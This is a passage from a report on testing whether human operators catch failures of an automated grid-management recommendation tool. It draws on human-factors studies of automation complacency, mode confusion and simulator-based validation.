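Better training alone may not close gaps like these, because people can be told about a limitation and still not expect it when it matters. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars, supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front. After the automated car had driven almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly swerved and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag.

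In two of the experiments, with 76 drivers between them, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle, although they had their eyes on it. Reminders had worked well at keeping drivers' eyes on the road, so inattention in the usual sense doesn't explain most of the crashes. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help either. In the larger experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to.

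Those 60 drivers had also received half an hour of training, in most cases in a classroom some days earlier. They were told that the car did not detect objects in the road, and watched a video about having to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of them (27%) crashed. In the other experiment, the drivers had only read a two-page manual, and five of 16 (31%) crashed. The groups are too small to rule out some benefit from the extra training, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

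Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed generally looked surprised, took hold of the wheel, steered and braked later than the others, and some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, despite having been told otherwise.

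The car's half hour of good driving seems to have outweighed the instructions. Most of these drivers could presumably have said in the classroom that the car would not avoid a garbage bag. But on the track they waited for it to steer, and some were still unsure when the three seconds ran out.

This reading calls for caution because the drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, with a safety driver in the back seat, and a few said a collision would probably not have been dangerous. No comparison group drove the route by hand, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle anyway. Still, most of the drivers avoided it, which suggests that three seconds was enough for someone who was ready to act.

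The power company should therefore test expectations as well as knowledge, and should do so after a long run of sound recommendations. In the morning, it could ask operators at a desk whether the tool can detect a stuck meter. That afternoon, after two hours of uneventful simulation, it could pause and ask:

*The meter on line 14 stopped updating four minutes ago. What will the tool's next recommendation be based on, and would you accept it?*

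An operator may say in the morning that the tool can't detect a stuck meter, then assume in the afternoon that it has allowed for one. This operator knows the limitation but isn't applying it. Another lecture on meters is unlikely to change that, but practice with a tool that occasionally fails might, because the operator would then experience the kind of failure the lecture described.

### Searching for disagreements between the system and the operator's model

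All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right question. For systems written as explicit rules, a computer can find the questions. The analyst describes the system as a state machine, which is a list of its possible states and a rule for which state follows each event. The analyst then writes a second, simpler state machine for what the operator believes about the system. A program runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree.

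Suppose the grid tool lets operators lock a line while a crew is working nearby, so that the tool won't recommend any action on it. Pressing a key locks the line, and pressing it again unlocks it. But the software also clears all locks whenever it reloads its map of the network, and the operator doesn't know this. The two machines are:

- *System:* a key press switches the lock on or off; a reload switches it off.
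- *Operator's model:* a key press switches the lock on or off; a reload has no effect on it.

Starting with the line unlocked, the program tries each event in turn and soon reaches a disagreement.

| Event | Actual state | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Operator presses the key | Locked | Locked |
| Map reloads | Unlocked | Locked |
| Operator presses the key again | Locked | Unlocked |

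After the reload, the tool could recommend an action on a line that the operator believes is locked. When the crew leaves and the operator presses the key to unlock the line, the software locks it instead. If the engineers change the software to keep the locks after a reload, the program finds only the two states in which the system and the operator agree.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA simulator study. A captain had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the function that would have stopped the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, so nothing was left to stop the aircraft at 5,000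 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

Rushby modeled a simplified autopilot and a pilot who plausibly believes that the function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height. The program found the same sequence of events in about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, and the program found a new disagreement. Correcting that one exposed another. A few simulator sessions could easily have missed these disagreements, since each session follows only one sequence of events.

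The method can also test a display. Rushby added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the function is armed, and found that a simple light would prevent surprises as long as the pilot checked it before each action. Some displays give the operator too little information. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann, who described an autopilot in service that left pilots unable to predict the results of certain actions. Degani and Heymann check the interface and the user manual together to determine whether someone who has only these could do every required task correctly.

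*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews other engineers' work with related methods. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities in a system's specification. They found 23 transitions where the specification left open what the system should do next, all caused by three ambiguities. Another check found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state.

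The weak point of the comparison is the operator's mental model, which analysts cannot observe directly and have to guess from training materials or interviews. Wrong answers in a prediction test would be good evidence of this model, because they show what operators believe. Rushby also acknowledges that the method leaves out other causes of error, such as failing to recall the right model or having too much to attend to.

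### Why a learned system is harder to compare

The lock has two states, but a grid with 40 lines, each open or closed, has about a trillion combinations, even before counting differences in the flows. The number alone may not rule out a search, since programs can sometimes process many states at once. Deciding what to leave out is harder. Rushby could ignore the aircraft's exact altitude and record only whether it was near the chosen height, because the autopilot's designers had written its rules in those terms. A trained model has no comparable list of modes. Two situations that look alike to an engineer may lead to different recommendations, and no short description will cover every case.

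Any mental model simple enough for an operator to remember will be wrong somewhere. A full comparison between that model and the system's behavior would produce an enormous list of disagreements, most of them harmless.

The company can still use the method on the ordinary software around the model, including the locks, the alarms and the switch to backup data. It can also check operators' beliefs one at a time. Suppose many operators believe that the tool never recommends opening a line when its neighbour is above 90% of its limit. The engineers can run the tool on their 50,000 generated situations and look for exceptions. Any they find are good items for the next prediction test. If they find none, the belief may still be false, because the 50,000 situations are only a sample.

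### Whether explanations and reliability information help

If operators can't maintain an accurate mental model of the tool, its display might give them the information they lack, such as an explanation of each recommendation or a record of how reliable the tool has been.

In four workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), psychologists and computer scientists who checked an AI system's grading of student tests wanted to know more about what the system could do and how it reached its decisions. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses and looking for points it had awarded wrongly. The workshops examined what overseers need from an interface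 and didn't measure whether explanations would help them catch more errors.

In principle, an explanation is useful if it gives the operator something to check. If the tool recommends opening line 12 and adds "line 14 has spare capacity", an operator who remembers that line 14 was nearly full an hour ago has a reason to look again. But if a stuck meter feeds both the tool and the display, the explanation will match what is on the screen, and the operator may trust a harmful recommendation more because of it. An explanation that lists the 30 readings that most influenced the model probably won't help an operator who has 10 minutes to act.

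There is more direct evidence for reliability information. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants made decisions with an AI system's advice. The study compared five ways of telling people how well the system performed. Giving its overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Telling participants how the system had performed on similar earlier cases did, and was especially valuable when the system was confident but wrong.

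Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues think this suggests that people learn how far to rely on a system more from seeing it perform than from explanations. That is possible, but the information may also have improved participants' decisions without teaching them how the system works. Reported understanding is also a weak measure, since the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment were largely unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge. Asking participants to predict the system's behavior would have been a better test of whether they had learned anything.

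For the grid tool, the overall figure would be 99.8% in the engineers' generated situations. An operator who sees that number on every recommendation can't use it to decide which ones to check. A message such as "in 1,000 situations like this one, 40 recommendations were harmful" appears only when relevant and gives the operator a reason to spend two of the 10 minutes checking.

To use the words "like this one", someone has to choose which features make two situations similar, and a choice that ignores maintenance would hide the problem completely. In a truly new situation, the screen should show that there are no similar cases instead of giving the overall figure. A stuck meter would also make the software pick the wrong comparison cases, so the message would be falsely reassuring.

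To find out how such a message affects its own operators, the company can show it to a randomly chosen half of them for a few months. All the operators then take the same prediction test, first without the message on the screen and then, for a second set of items, with it. If the first group does better only while the message is visible, they are using it as an instrument rather than learning from it. The company should then keep the message on the screen and include its failure among the faults it stages in the simulator.

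## Building and running the simulator test

The power company now has a claim about its operators, criteria for passing and a shortlist of failures. It wants to know what its operators will do in the control room, but it can only watch 30 of them in a simulator. A badly built test could wrongly pass or fail the arrangement. In *Integrated System Validation*, written for the NRC in 1997, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out what would justify drawing conclusions about a real plant from a simulator.

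They argue that no test can prove a design will perform acceptably in every circumstance. A test can only show that the design withstood attempts to make it fail, so passing an easy test is weak evidence that the design works. A convincing test needs four kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | How the grid test could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulator, people and situations resemble those in service | The simulated evening peak has no phone calls |
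| Performance representation | The measures cover everything important about performance | Testers record the rejected recommendation but not the second line that the operator's remedy overloads |
| Test design | The procedure itself doesn't change the results | The instructor stops chatting just before each failure |
| Statistical conclusion | The data are strong enough to support the verdict | The company takes five successes out of five as proof of a 90% rate |

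For system representation, O'Hara and colleagues separate what stays the same in every run from what varies. The screens and the model of the plant stay the same, so they have to match the real screens and plant closely. Operators and situations vary, and no test can include them all. Even with a perfect simulator, the company therefore needs a sample that covers the differences likely to affect performance, such as operators' experience, which shift they work, and whether a written procedure fits the situation.

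### Choosing the simulator

The most convincing and most expensive option is a replica of the control room, connected to a model that recalculates the flows after every switching action. O'Hara and colleagues want a replica to include every display and control, even those a scenario doesn't call for. This especially affects how quickly operators notice a problem, since an operator with four displays will find a rising flow sooner than one with thirty. Readings should reach the screen with the same delay as in real operation, and the room should be about as noisy as the real one. Testers should check all of this before the first trial.

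Some decisions can be tested with a much simpler simulation. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, argue that a simulation needs only the essentials of the decision, provided clinicians have the information and tools they would expect in practice. They gave 34 medical students nine cases on a computer, each with a short description of the patient and a chest X-ray that the students could enlarge and adjust. The students saw correct advice for three cases, incorrect advice for three, and no advice for the other three. Their diagnoses were right 60% of the time without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice.

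A student reading an X-ray already knows where to look. A similar desktop exercise could show whether grid operators diagnose a bad recommendation once they are examining it, but not whether they would notice the problem between phone calls or send the command to the right breaker. The company could test a dozen failures on a desktop and use the replica only for the failures its claims depend on.

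In that experiment, the researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as the software's output, a technique called Wizard of Oz. In a live version, a hidden experimenter watches the participant's screen and sends recommendations as if they came from the system. Testers can do this before the tool is built, and they can control exactly what goes wrong and when. But an experimenter who invents errors will probably invent the kind people make, while a trained model's errors may be stranger and come with higher confidence. It is safer to have the experimenter choose from recommendations the real tool has produced, keep their original confidence scores, and send them after the tool's usual delay. The final test should use the tool itself, in the version operators use.

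### Recruiting operators and testers

O'Hara and colleagues advise against using people from the organisation that designed the system, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews chosen because they are known to be good. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which followed from its review of the 737 MAX reports, gives more detailed guidance for aviation. For certification tests, it ranks airline pilots first and the manufacturer's development test pilots last. In early development the order is roughly reversed, because test pilots are better at finding faults in an unfinished design.

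GAMA defines a "naïve" pilot as one who has not seen the test plan and did not help develop the system. If the test covers a whole aircraft, the pilot must also never have flown it. The power company should adopt only the first two conditions, because its operators have used the tool for months and it wants to measure, partly, how that use has affected them.

Experience is especially important because novices and veterans may make different errors. GAMA recommends including some pilots close to the minimum hours needed to fly the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000 hours. It also suggests mixing captains and first officers, and drawing both members of a crew from the same airline so that they share procedures. The grid company has the advantage of a complete list of its operators, which it can divide by shift and experience before drawing names at random from each group.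 Asking for volunteers would be easier, but the operators least comfortable with the tool might stay away.

The target of three to five crews in GAMA's guidance suits a search for design problems. *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* describes a smaller test, in which Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2018) had one crew of four try out a new turbine control system for a nuclear plant. The test revealed several problems that needed fixing, but its results from one crew couldn't establish how often crews in general would succeed, which is the subject of the power company's claim.

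GAMA wants participants trained well enough that nobody can blame a poor result on lack of training, which makes sense for a manufacturer testing its design. The power company, however, is testing its whole arrangement, including the training. If it gives the 30 participants an extra day's course, the result will apply only to operators who have taken that course. O'Hara and colleagues therefore ask for training very similar to what staff will actually receive. GAMA also warns against dwelling on one failure during training, because participants will then expect it in the test.

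The testers also need some independence from the design, although the people who built a system know most about how it works. Braarud and colleagues therefore formed two teams. The lead team had played no part in the earlier design and testing. It drafted the scenarios and measures, discussed them with a support team that knew the plant and the upgrade, and made every final decision. For the grid test, the tool's supplier could join the support team and point out unrealistic scenarios, but it would have no power to remove scenarios that might make the tool look bad.

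### The run-up to the failure

Participants first need practice until the simulator no longer slows them down. O'Hara and colleagues recommend continuing until performance changes little from one run to the next, without rehearsing the test scenarios. In the test session, the tool should then give sound recommendations long enough for operators to settle into their usual way of working with it.

Operators also need other work to do during the test. For the evening peak, the company can copy the calls, alarms and maintenance requests from a real shift. For the night shift, it should keep the workload as light as on a real one and run the test at night, since the performance of alert operators in the afternoon is a poor guide to how tired ones perform at four in the morning.

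In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) built a run-up of this kind for 20 working Airbus A330 pilots in ten crews. They invited the pilots to an "observation study" without saying what it would involve. Each crew joined a simulated Atlantic crossing about two thirds of the way through the cruise. The briefing papers listed one of the two fuel-management computers as out of service, which would matter later, and a hydraulic fault included only as a distraction. Other A330 pilots played the air traffic controllers, mostly from a script.

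The failure was a fuel leak, and faults in the automatic fuel management made it hard to recognise. The researchers set the leak at 1.5 kilograms a second, fast enough for crews to notice and slow enough to leave several airports within reach. Each session ended after 50 to 75 minutes, when the crew announced where it would divert, and the researchers calculated how the rest of the flight would have gone. The best crew would have landed with about 4,500 kilograms of fuel, while the worst would have been about 500 kilograms short. Because results varied this much among pilots qualified on the same aircraft, a trial with only one or two crews could have given a misleading impression of how well such pilots cope.

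Anyone who enters a simulator expects some trouble, however the session is described. The power company can weaken that expectation by hiding the test among routine sessions. If every operator attends three sessions a year and the failure appears in one of them, chosen at random, most sessions will pass without incident. This takes 90 sessions instead of 30, but the other 60 can serve as ordinary training.

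### Injecting the failure at its cause

To stage the harmful recommendation that results from a stuck meter, testers could replace the tool's recommendation with a harmful one and leave everything else alone, or they could freeze the simulated meter and let the tool compute a recommendation from the false reading. The operator sees the same recommendation either way, but the control room meter shows the false reading only if the testers freeze it.

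| What the operator can see | Testers replace the recommendation | Testers freeze the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on the neighbouring line | Climbs after the action | Stays at the old value |
| Substation figures | Add up | Don't add up |
| Overload alarm driven by that meter | Sounds | Stays silent |
| Maintenance screen | Normal | May show a meter warning |
| Tool's next recommendations | Sound | May also be harmful |

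Replacing only the recommendation makes the test easier than the real failure, just as Boeing's 737 MAX trials were easier because they left out the alarms. O'Hara and colleagues make the related point that one failure in connected systems can spread and cause others. Testers who add these side effects by hand will include only those they have thought of.

When the model misjudges a situation even though all its data are correct, the situation itself causes the error, so the testers need one from the engineers' error search in which the current version of the tool recommends the wrong line. They should run that situation several times without an operator to confirm that the tool makes the error every time. If retraining has removed the error, they can replay the old version's output in the same grid conditions, and should record that they did so.

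Injecting the fault at its cause gives testers less control over the run. The tool may produce its harmful recommendation a minute earlier in one run than in another because the operator has already changed the flows. An operator may also accidentally prevent the failure by closing the line that makes the situation dangerous. The test plan should state in advance whether such a run counts, so that testers aren't tempted to decide after seeing the result.

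The people who play other roles can spoil a run too. If an operator calls a field engineer to ask about line 14, a helpful answer might solve the problem for the operator. O'Hara and colleagues recommend scripted replies to such calls, and fixed rules for when to start a run, when to stop it, and what to do if the simulator breaks down. They also recommend keeping both operators and test staff blind where possible. The colleague who answers the phone shouldn't know whether that day's session contains a failure, since a change of tone would give it away.

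### Recording and debriefing

The simulator should log every recommendation, command and reading with timestamps from one clock, and record video and sound to show what the operator looked at and said. These records establish whether the operator stopped the harm in time. They are weaker evidence about why an operator failed, because a person can look at a reading without registering it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found a good way to separate these cases. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system while a software aid diagnosed its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each participant had checked. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, the program stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid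 had proposed, which readings the participant had checked, and what those readings were.

Eleven of the 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one participant knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. In a log of clicks alone, all five who opened every reading would have appeared to make a full check, although checking hadn't helped most of them.

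Grid operators shouldn't have to click to reveal each reading, because that would change their work. The testers can easily copy the questions, but they should change when they ask them. An operator who accepts a harmful recommendation still has the rest of the 10 minutes to reverse it, so stopping the run at acceptance would count a recoverable mistake as a failure. The run should continue until the operator has fixed the problem or the line disconnects. The testers should then ask their questions immediately, before showing any video, because a replay will show the operator what they missed.

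Mohrmann and colleagues interviewed the two pilots of each crew together, which helped them understand the crew's reasoning. Interviewing each pilot separately first would have been more reliable for finding out who noticed what, since hearing one pilot's account can easily change what the other remembers.

Testers also use the debriefing to explain any deception, ask participants not to tell colleagues about the failure, and find out whether participants expected it. "When did you first suspect that something would go wrong today?" is more useful than "Were you surprised?", because anyone who did badly may be tempted to say yes to the second question. Operators will answer more honestly if the company has promised beforehand not to use individual results in appraisals.

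### What surprise does to trained people

Professionals who handle a failure perfectly in training may not recognise it in another form. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), who tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency that matched those they had practised. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances unlike those in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

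These pilots had just given the right responses, so they knew them. In Geven's view, they lacked practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. If the power company tests its operators on the example from their training course, it may get 30 passes and learn only that the operators remember the course.

Startled or surprised pilots can also drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind, according to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. A grid operator in that state might reject every recommendation on the list, including the one that would relieve the line.

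The evidence is mixed, though. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, cite one study in which pilots did significantly worse when an engine failure was unexpected, and another that found no significant difference between expected and unexpected events. They suggest that the flight's complexity and the pilot's familiarity with it may explain the disagreement.

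Experiments by Peng and colleagues show how hard it is to keep an event unexpected. In one, 27 trainee pilots flew two tasks of about 15 minutes in a simulated light aircraft. In one task the main attitude and heading instruments failed, and in the other a sudden tailwind caused a stall. Each event came two minutes into the task. By the start of the second task, trainees had good reason to expect another event, so the experiment is better evidence about urgency than about surprise. Flying errors were somewhat larger with the stall, but heart rate and anxiety hardly differed, and the researchers think the trainees may have half expected a malfunction.

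An operator can be unprepared because they expect no failure, expect one at another time, or expect a different kind. Casner and colleagues changed how each emergency appeared, but the pilots presumably still knew that a simulator session would include emergencies. If a tool failed after working for years, its operators would be unprepared in all these ways at once, so the grid test should reproduce all of them together.

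### The first failure happens only once

Seeing a system fail changes how people use it more than a warning does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey with a life-support simulation, in which 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those participants tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly, and this tendency was stronger among people who had never experienced a failure, for example in training.

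Reichenbach and colleagues measured the effect on the decision itself. Their 88 participants were engineering students who had first learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test on it. The researchers told all of them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it. Half of them then received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Everyone received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. The researchers had announced a longer session than they planned to run, to keep participants from guessing when it would end.

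| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it: first failure | Followed it: second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

If everyone had seen one failure for practice before the test, the measured error rate would have been about 5%, compared with about 20% for people seeing a failure for the first time. These percentages are based on small counts, so the true ratio could be well above or below four to one, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

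In the longer sessions, participants who had seen an early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they didn't check it any less. They continued to open 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. A testing team therefore can't get operators to behave as they did before seeing a failure by running the aid without failures for an hour or two. The experiment didn't test whether a gap of months would work.

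The number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference. That is mildly reassuring for a company that can't give each operator a whole day of run-up, but 20 diagnoses in two hours provide much less experience than a year of service. That difference is another reason to test operators who have used the tool on the job.

Experiencing one kind of failure may prepare operators only for that kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an aid that missed faults altogether, and only told the others that failures might happen. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarm and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one. An operator at the power company who has dealt with missing advice may therefore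 still be almost as unprepared for wrong advice as before, though with so few participants this is only a reasonable guess.

The company has to trade realism against the amount of data when it decides how many failures to stage per person. Staging one each gives realistic results, but only 30 of them, and the company can't tell an unreliable operator from a reliable one who had a bad day. It can collect much more data by staging many failures per person, but the operators will then be expecting the tool to fail.

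### What repeated failures can measure

The best case for repetition comes from driving. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had 20 people supervise a simulated car that steered itself around a bend. In each of 192 trials lasting 15 seconds, the steering began to drift without warning, and the driver had to take over before the car left the road. Without intervention, the car would have left the road in almost 20 seconds with the mildest failures and just over two with the most severe. Half the trials used a small set of failures that each driver experienced many times. The other half varied the severity, timing and direction of the drift so that drivers couldn't just learn a few patterns.

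With so many trials per driver, the researchers could separate two kinds of variation in how much time drivers had left when they took over. About 61% of the variation their model predicted came from differences among the same driver's responses, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. The same person might respond promptly to one failure and late to the next. With only one trial each, a driver who happened to respond late would have looked like a slow driver.

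Testing each driver on repeated failures also made it possible to measure small effects that would be hard to detect with one failure per person. In half the trials, drivers had to listen for particular letters in a stream of spoken letters, which cut the time they had left by about a tenth of a second on average.

However, the drivers knew that a failure was coming every 15 seconds, and Mole and colleagues say their predictions are a best case. When a failure leaves two seconds before the car crosses the edge, their model predicts that an undistracted driver will leave the road 1.3% of the time. But earlier studies of planned takeovers suggest that people respond about a second later when they aren't expecting one. The nearly 4,000 trials didn't measure this delay. When the researchers added that second, the prediction for two typical British bends rose to more than 75%.

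### A design that uses both

The company can collect both kinds of data if it does so in the right order and keeps them separate. A workable plan for 30 operators has three steps.

1. Each operator meets one failure, unannounced, in a session that otherwise resembles normal work. All 30 face the kind of failure named in the claim, but on different lines and at different times, so that a colleague's story is of little help. Only these 30 results count towards the pass criteria.
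2. In later sessions, each operator meets six more failures of several kinds, mixed with many sound recommendations. Every failure appears early for some operators and late for others, so that practice doesn't favour one kind.
3. The analysts compare the first failures with the later ones, and report the two success rates separately.

Suppose operators stop 24 of the 30 first failures (80%) and 171 of the 180 later ones (95%). Pooling them gives 195 out of 210, or 93%, which would appear to satisfy a claim that operators stop nine in ten failures, even though operators who hadn't seen a failure before fell well short of that rate.

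The later runs can still show things that the first ones can't. If two operators account for all nine of the later misses, those two need help. If nine different operators missed one failure each, any operator can miss one, and a better alarm will probably do more good than extra training for a few. The later runs can also show whether operators take longer to notice a failure at night or with a stuck meter. To apply such a finding to first failures, the company has to assume that night work slows surprised operators about as much as prepared ones. It can check this roughly by staging half the first failures at night.

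The success rate in service depends on how often the tool fails there. If operators see a harmful recommendation only once in several years, nearly every case will be an operator's first, and 80% is the better estimate. If they see one every month, most will soon be experienced, and the rate should move towards 95%. The test also gives the 30 operators who take it experience of the tool failing, so they may well do better afterwards than the 80% they scored, but their untested colleagues won't have that experience.

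A company with several claims to test can't treat the same operator's first encounters with wrong advice and with missing advice as two independent first failures, unless the effect of experience really is as specific to the type of failure as Bahner and colleagues found. It would be safer to divide the operators between the claims, although this would give fewer results for each.

GAMA warns that repeated demanding failures can tire pilots, reduce their confidence, and teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly. Grid operators who spend a week catching bad recommendations might return to work and reject good ones. Spreading the later sessions over several months, with mostly sound recommendations in each, should reduce that risk.

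### Signs of a spoiled trial

Some faults in a test are visible in its own records, if the testers look for them before they announce the result.

- **Participants knew in advance.** Word travels quickly on a shift. Mohrmann and colleagues fitted all their sessions into one week to limit this. If 10 of the first 15 operators stop the failure and 14 of the last 15 do, somebody may have talked. A rise at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so it is a reason to ask questions and not proof.
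- **Failures were implausibly frequent.** Half of the advice that Lyell and colleagues' students saw was wrong. Anyone who worked this out could have started to distrust all of it, so the harm from rare bad advice might be larger than the experiment suggests. In the grid test, operators who begin to reject sound recommendations partway through a session have probably noticed a pattern.
- **Participants were unusually skilled.** The company can compare their experience, and their scores on the test of understanding, with those of all its operators. If the participants average 12 years in the job and the whole staff averages 7, the result describes the veterans.
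- **There was no competing work.** Testers can count the calls and alarms in each session and compare them with the control-room log. They can also ask operators to rate the workload and realism, as Mohrmann and colleagues did. Their pilots rated the events as highly realistic but the simulator itself less so, partly because it didn't handle like an A330 when flown by hand. That mattered little in a scenario flown on autopilot.

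The company can't repeat a spoiled trial with the same 30 operators, because they have already had their first failure. O'Hara and colleagues recommend running a pilot study first to find problems in the procedure, preferably with people who won't take part in the real test. If the company employs 70 operators, it could use five for the pilot study and 30 for the test, and keep the remaining 35 away from both in case it needs them.

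## Scoring the trials and deciding how many operators are needed

An operator passes if the neighbouring line stays connected, which is usually easy to check. Finding out why an operator failed takes more work, as does deciding what to infer from 24 successes in 30 about the operators the company hasn't tested.

### Scoring each stage from the logs

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of experiments on how people detect failures in automated systems. One early analysis, by Curry and Gai, treated detecting, identifying and correcting a failure as separate stages. The power company can score the same stages, and whether operators meet its time limit, if it decides before the first run what will count as evidence for each.

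| Stage | What counts as success | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The operator mentions the neighbouring line's flow, opens its chart, or does something about it | Screen log and sound recording |
| Diagnosed | The operator names the switching action as the cause | Sound recording; questions straight after the run |
| Acted | The operator rejects the recommendation, or sends the right command to the right breaker | Command log |
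| In time | The correction takes effect before the neighbouring line disconnects | Simulator's record of the grid |

Suppose that after 40 seconds an operator accepts the recommendation to open line 12. At 5:30 they open the chart for line 14, and at 8:10 they say that line 14 is filling up because line 12 is open. They are still on the phone to a supervisor when line 14 disconnects at 10:00. This operator noticed and diagnosed the problem but didn't act. Nobody can log a decision directly, so the 1 minute 50 seconds between the diagnosis and the end of the run is the best evidence that the operator hesitated.

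If an operator rejects the recommendation at once because the flows look odd, scorers should record the diagnosis as "not needed". Two people should score each recording separately, because "noticed" in particular is a matter of judgement.

The results for the 30 first failures might then be:

| Stage | Operators who got this far | Operators who succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30 | 27 | 90% |
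| Diagnosed, or didn't need to | 27 | 26 | 96% |
| Acted | 26 | 25 | 96% |
| In time | 25 | 24 | 96% |

Half the failures happened because the operator never noticed the problem, which suggests that a better alarm would help. But that half is only three people, and testing another 30 operators could easily change which stages account for the most failures.

Scorers should also record what kind of wrong action an operator took. In a 1968 experiment that Gawron describes, pilots facing autopilot failures misidentified the failed axis, disconnected the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot. A grid operator might similarly blame the wrong line, command the wrong breaker, or turn off the tool and lose its sound advice too.

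Successful runs can also provide useful evidence. In its 2016 guidance on testing medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to record "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake that could cause harm but recovers in time. An operator who commands the wrong breaker and corrects the mistake at 9:30 has passed, but the two breakers may still need clearer names.

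### Counting omission and commission errors

Small differences in a scoring rule can change the error count. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

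Skitka counted an omission error only if the student did nothing, since any button press, even the wrong one, showed that the student had noticed the event. Counting wrong presses as errors too would have measured noticing and acting together. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The exact figure for aided students is uncertain because 2.44 misses in six implies 59% accuracy, but the report elsewhere gives 65%.

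A commission error was any response that matched the aid's wrong instruction. The aided students made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, and nearly a quarter of them made all six. They still gave more correct responses than the unaided students over the full 100 events, about 89 compared with 84. An aid can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its errors.

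### Why recollections are weak evidence

Cockpit experiments by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues give testers reason to be cautious about relying on operators' own accounts of what they saw. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes pilots who shut down an engine after an automated fire warning. They justified the shutdown by citing several other indicators they remembered confirming the fire, but none of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what a real engine fire should look like and tend to see what they expect.

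Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials on a simulated flight. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to a false message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message alone was not enough reason to do so, and they presumably believed that they followed this rule. A company that relied on the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that its pilots cross-checked their warnings.

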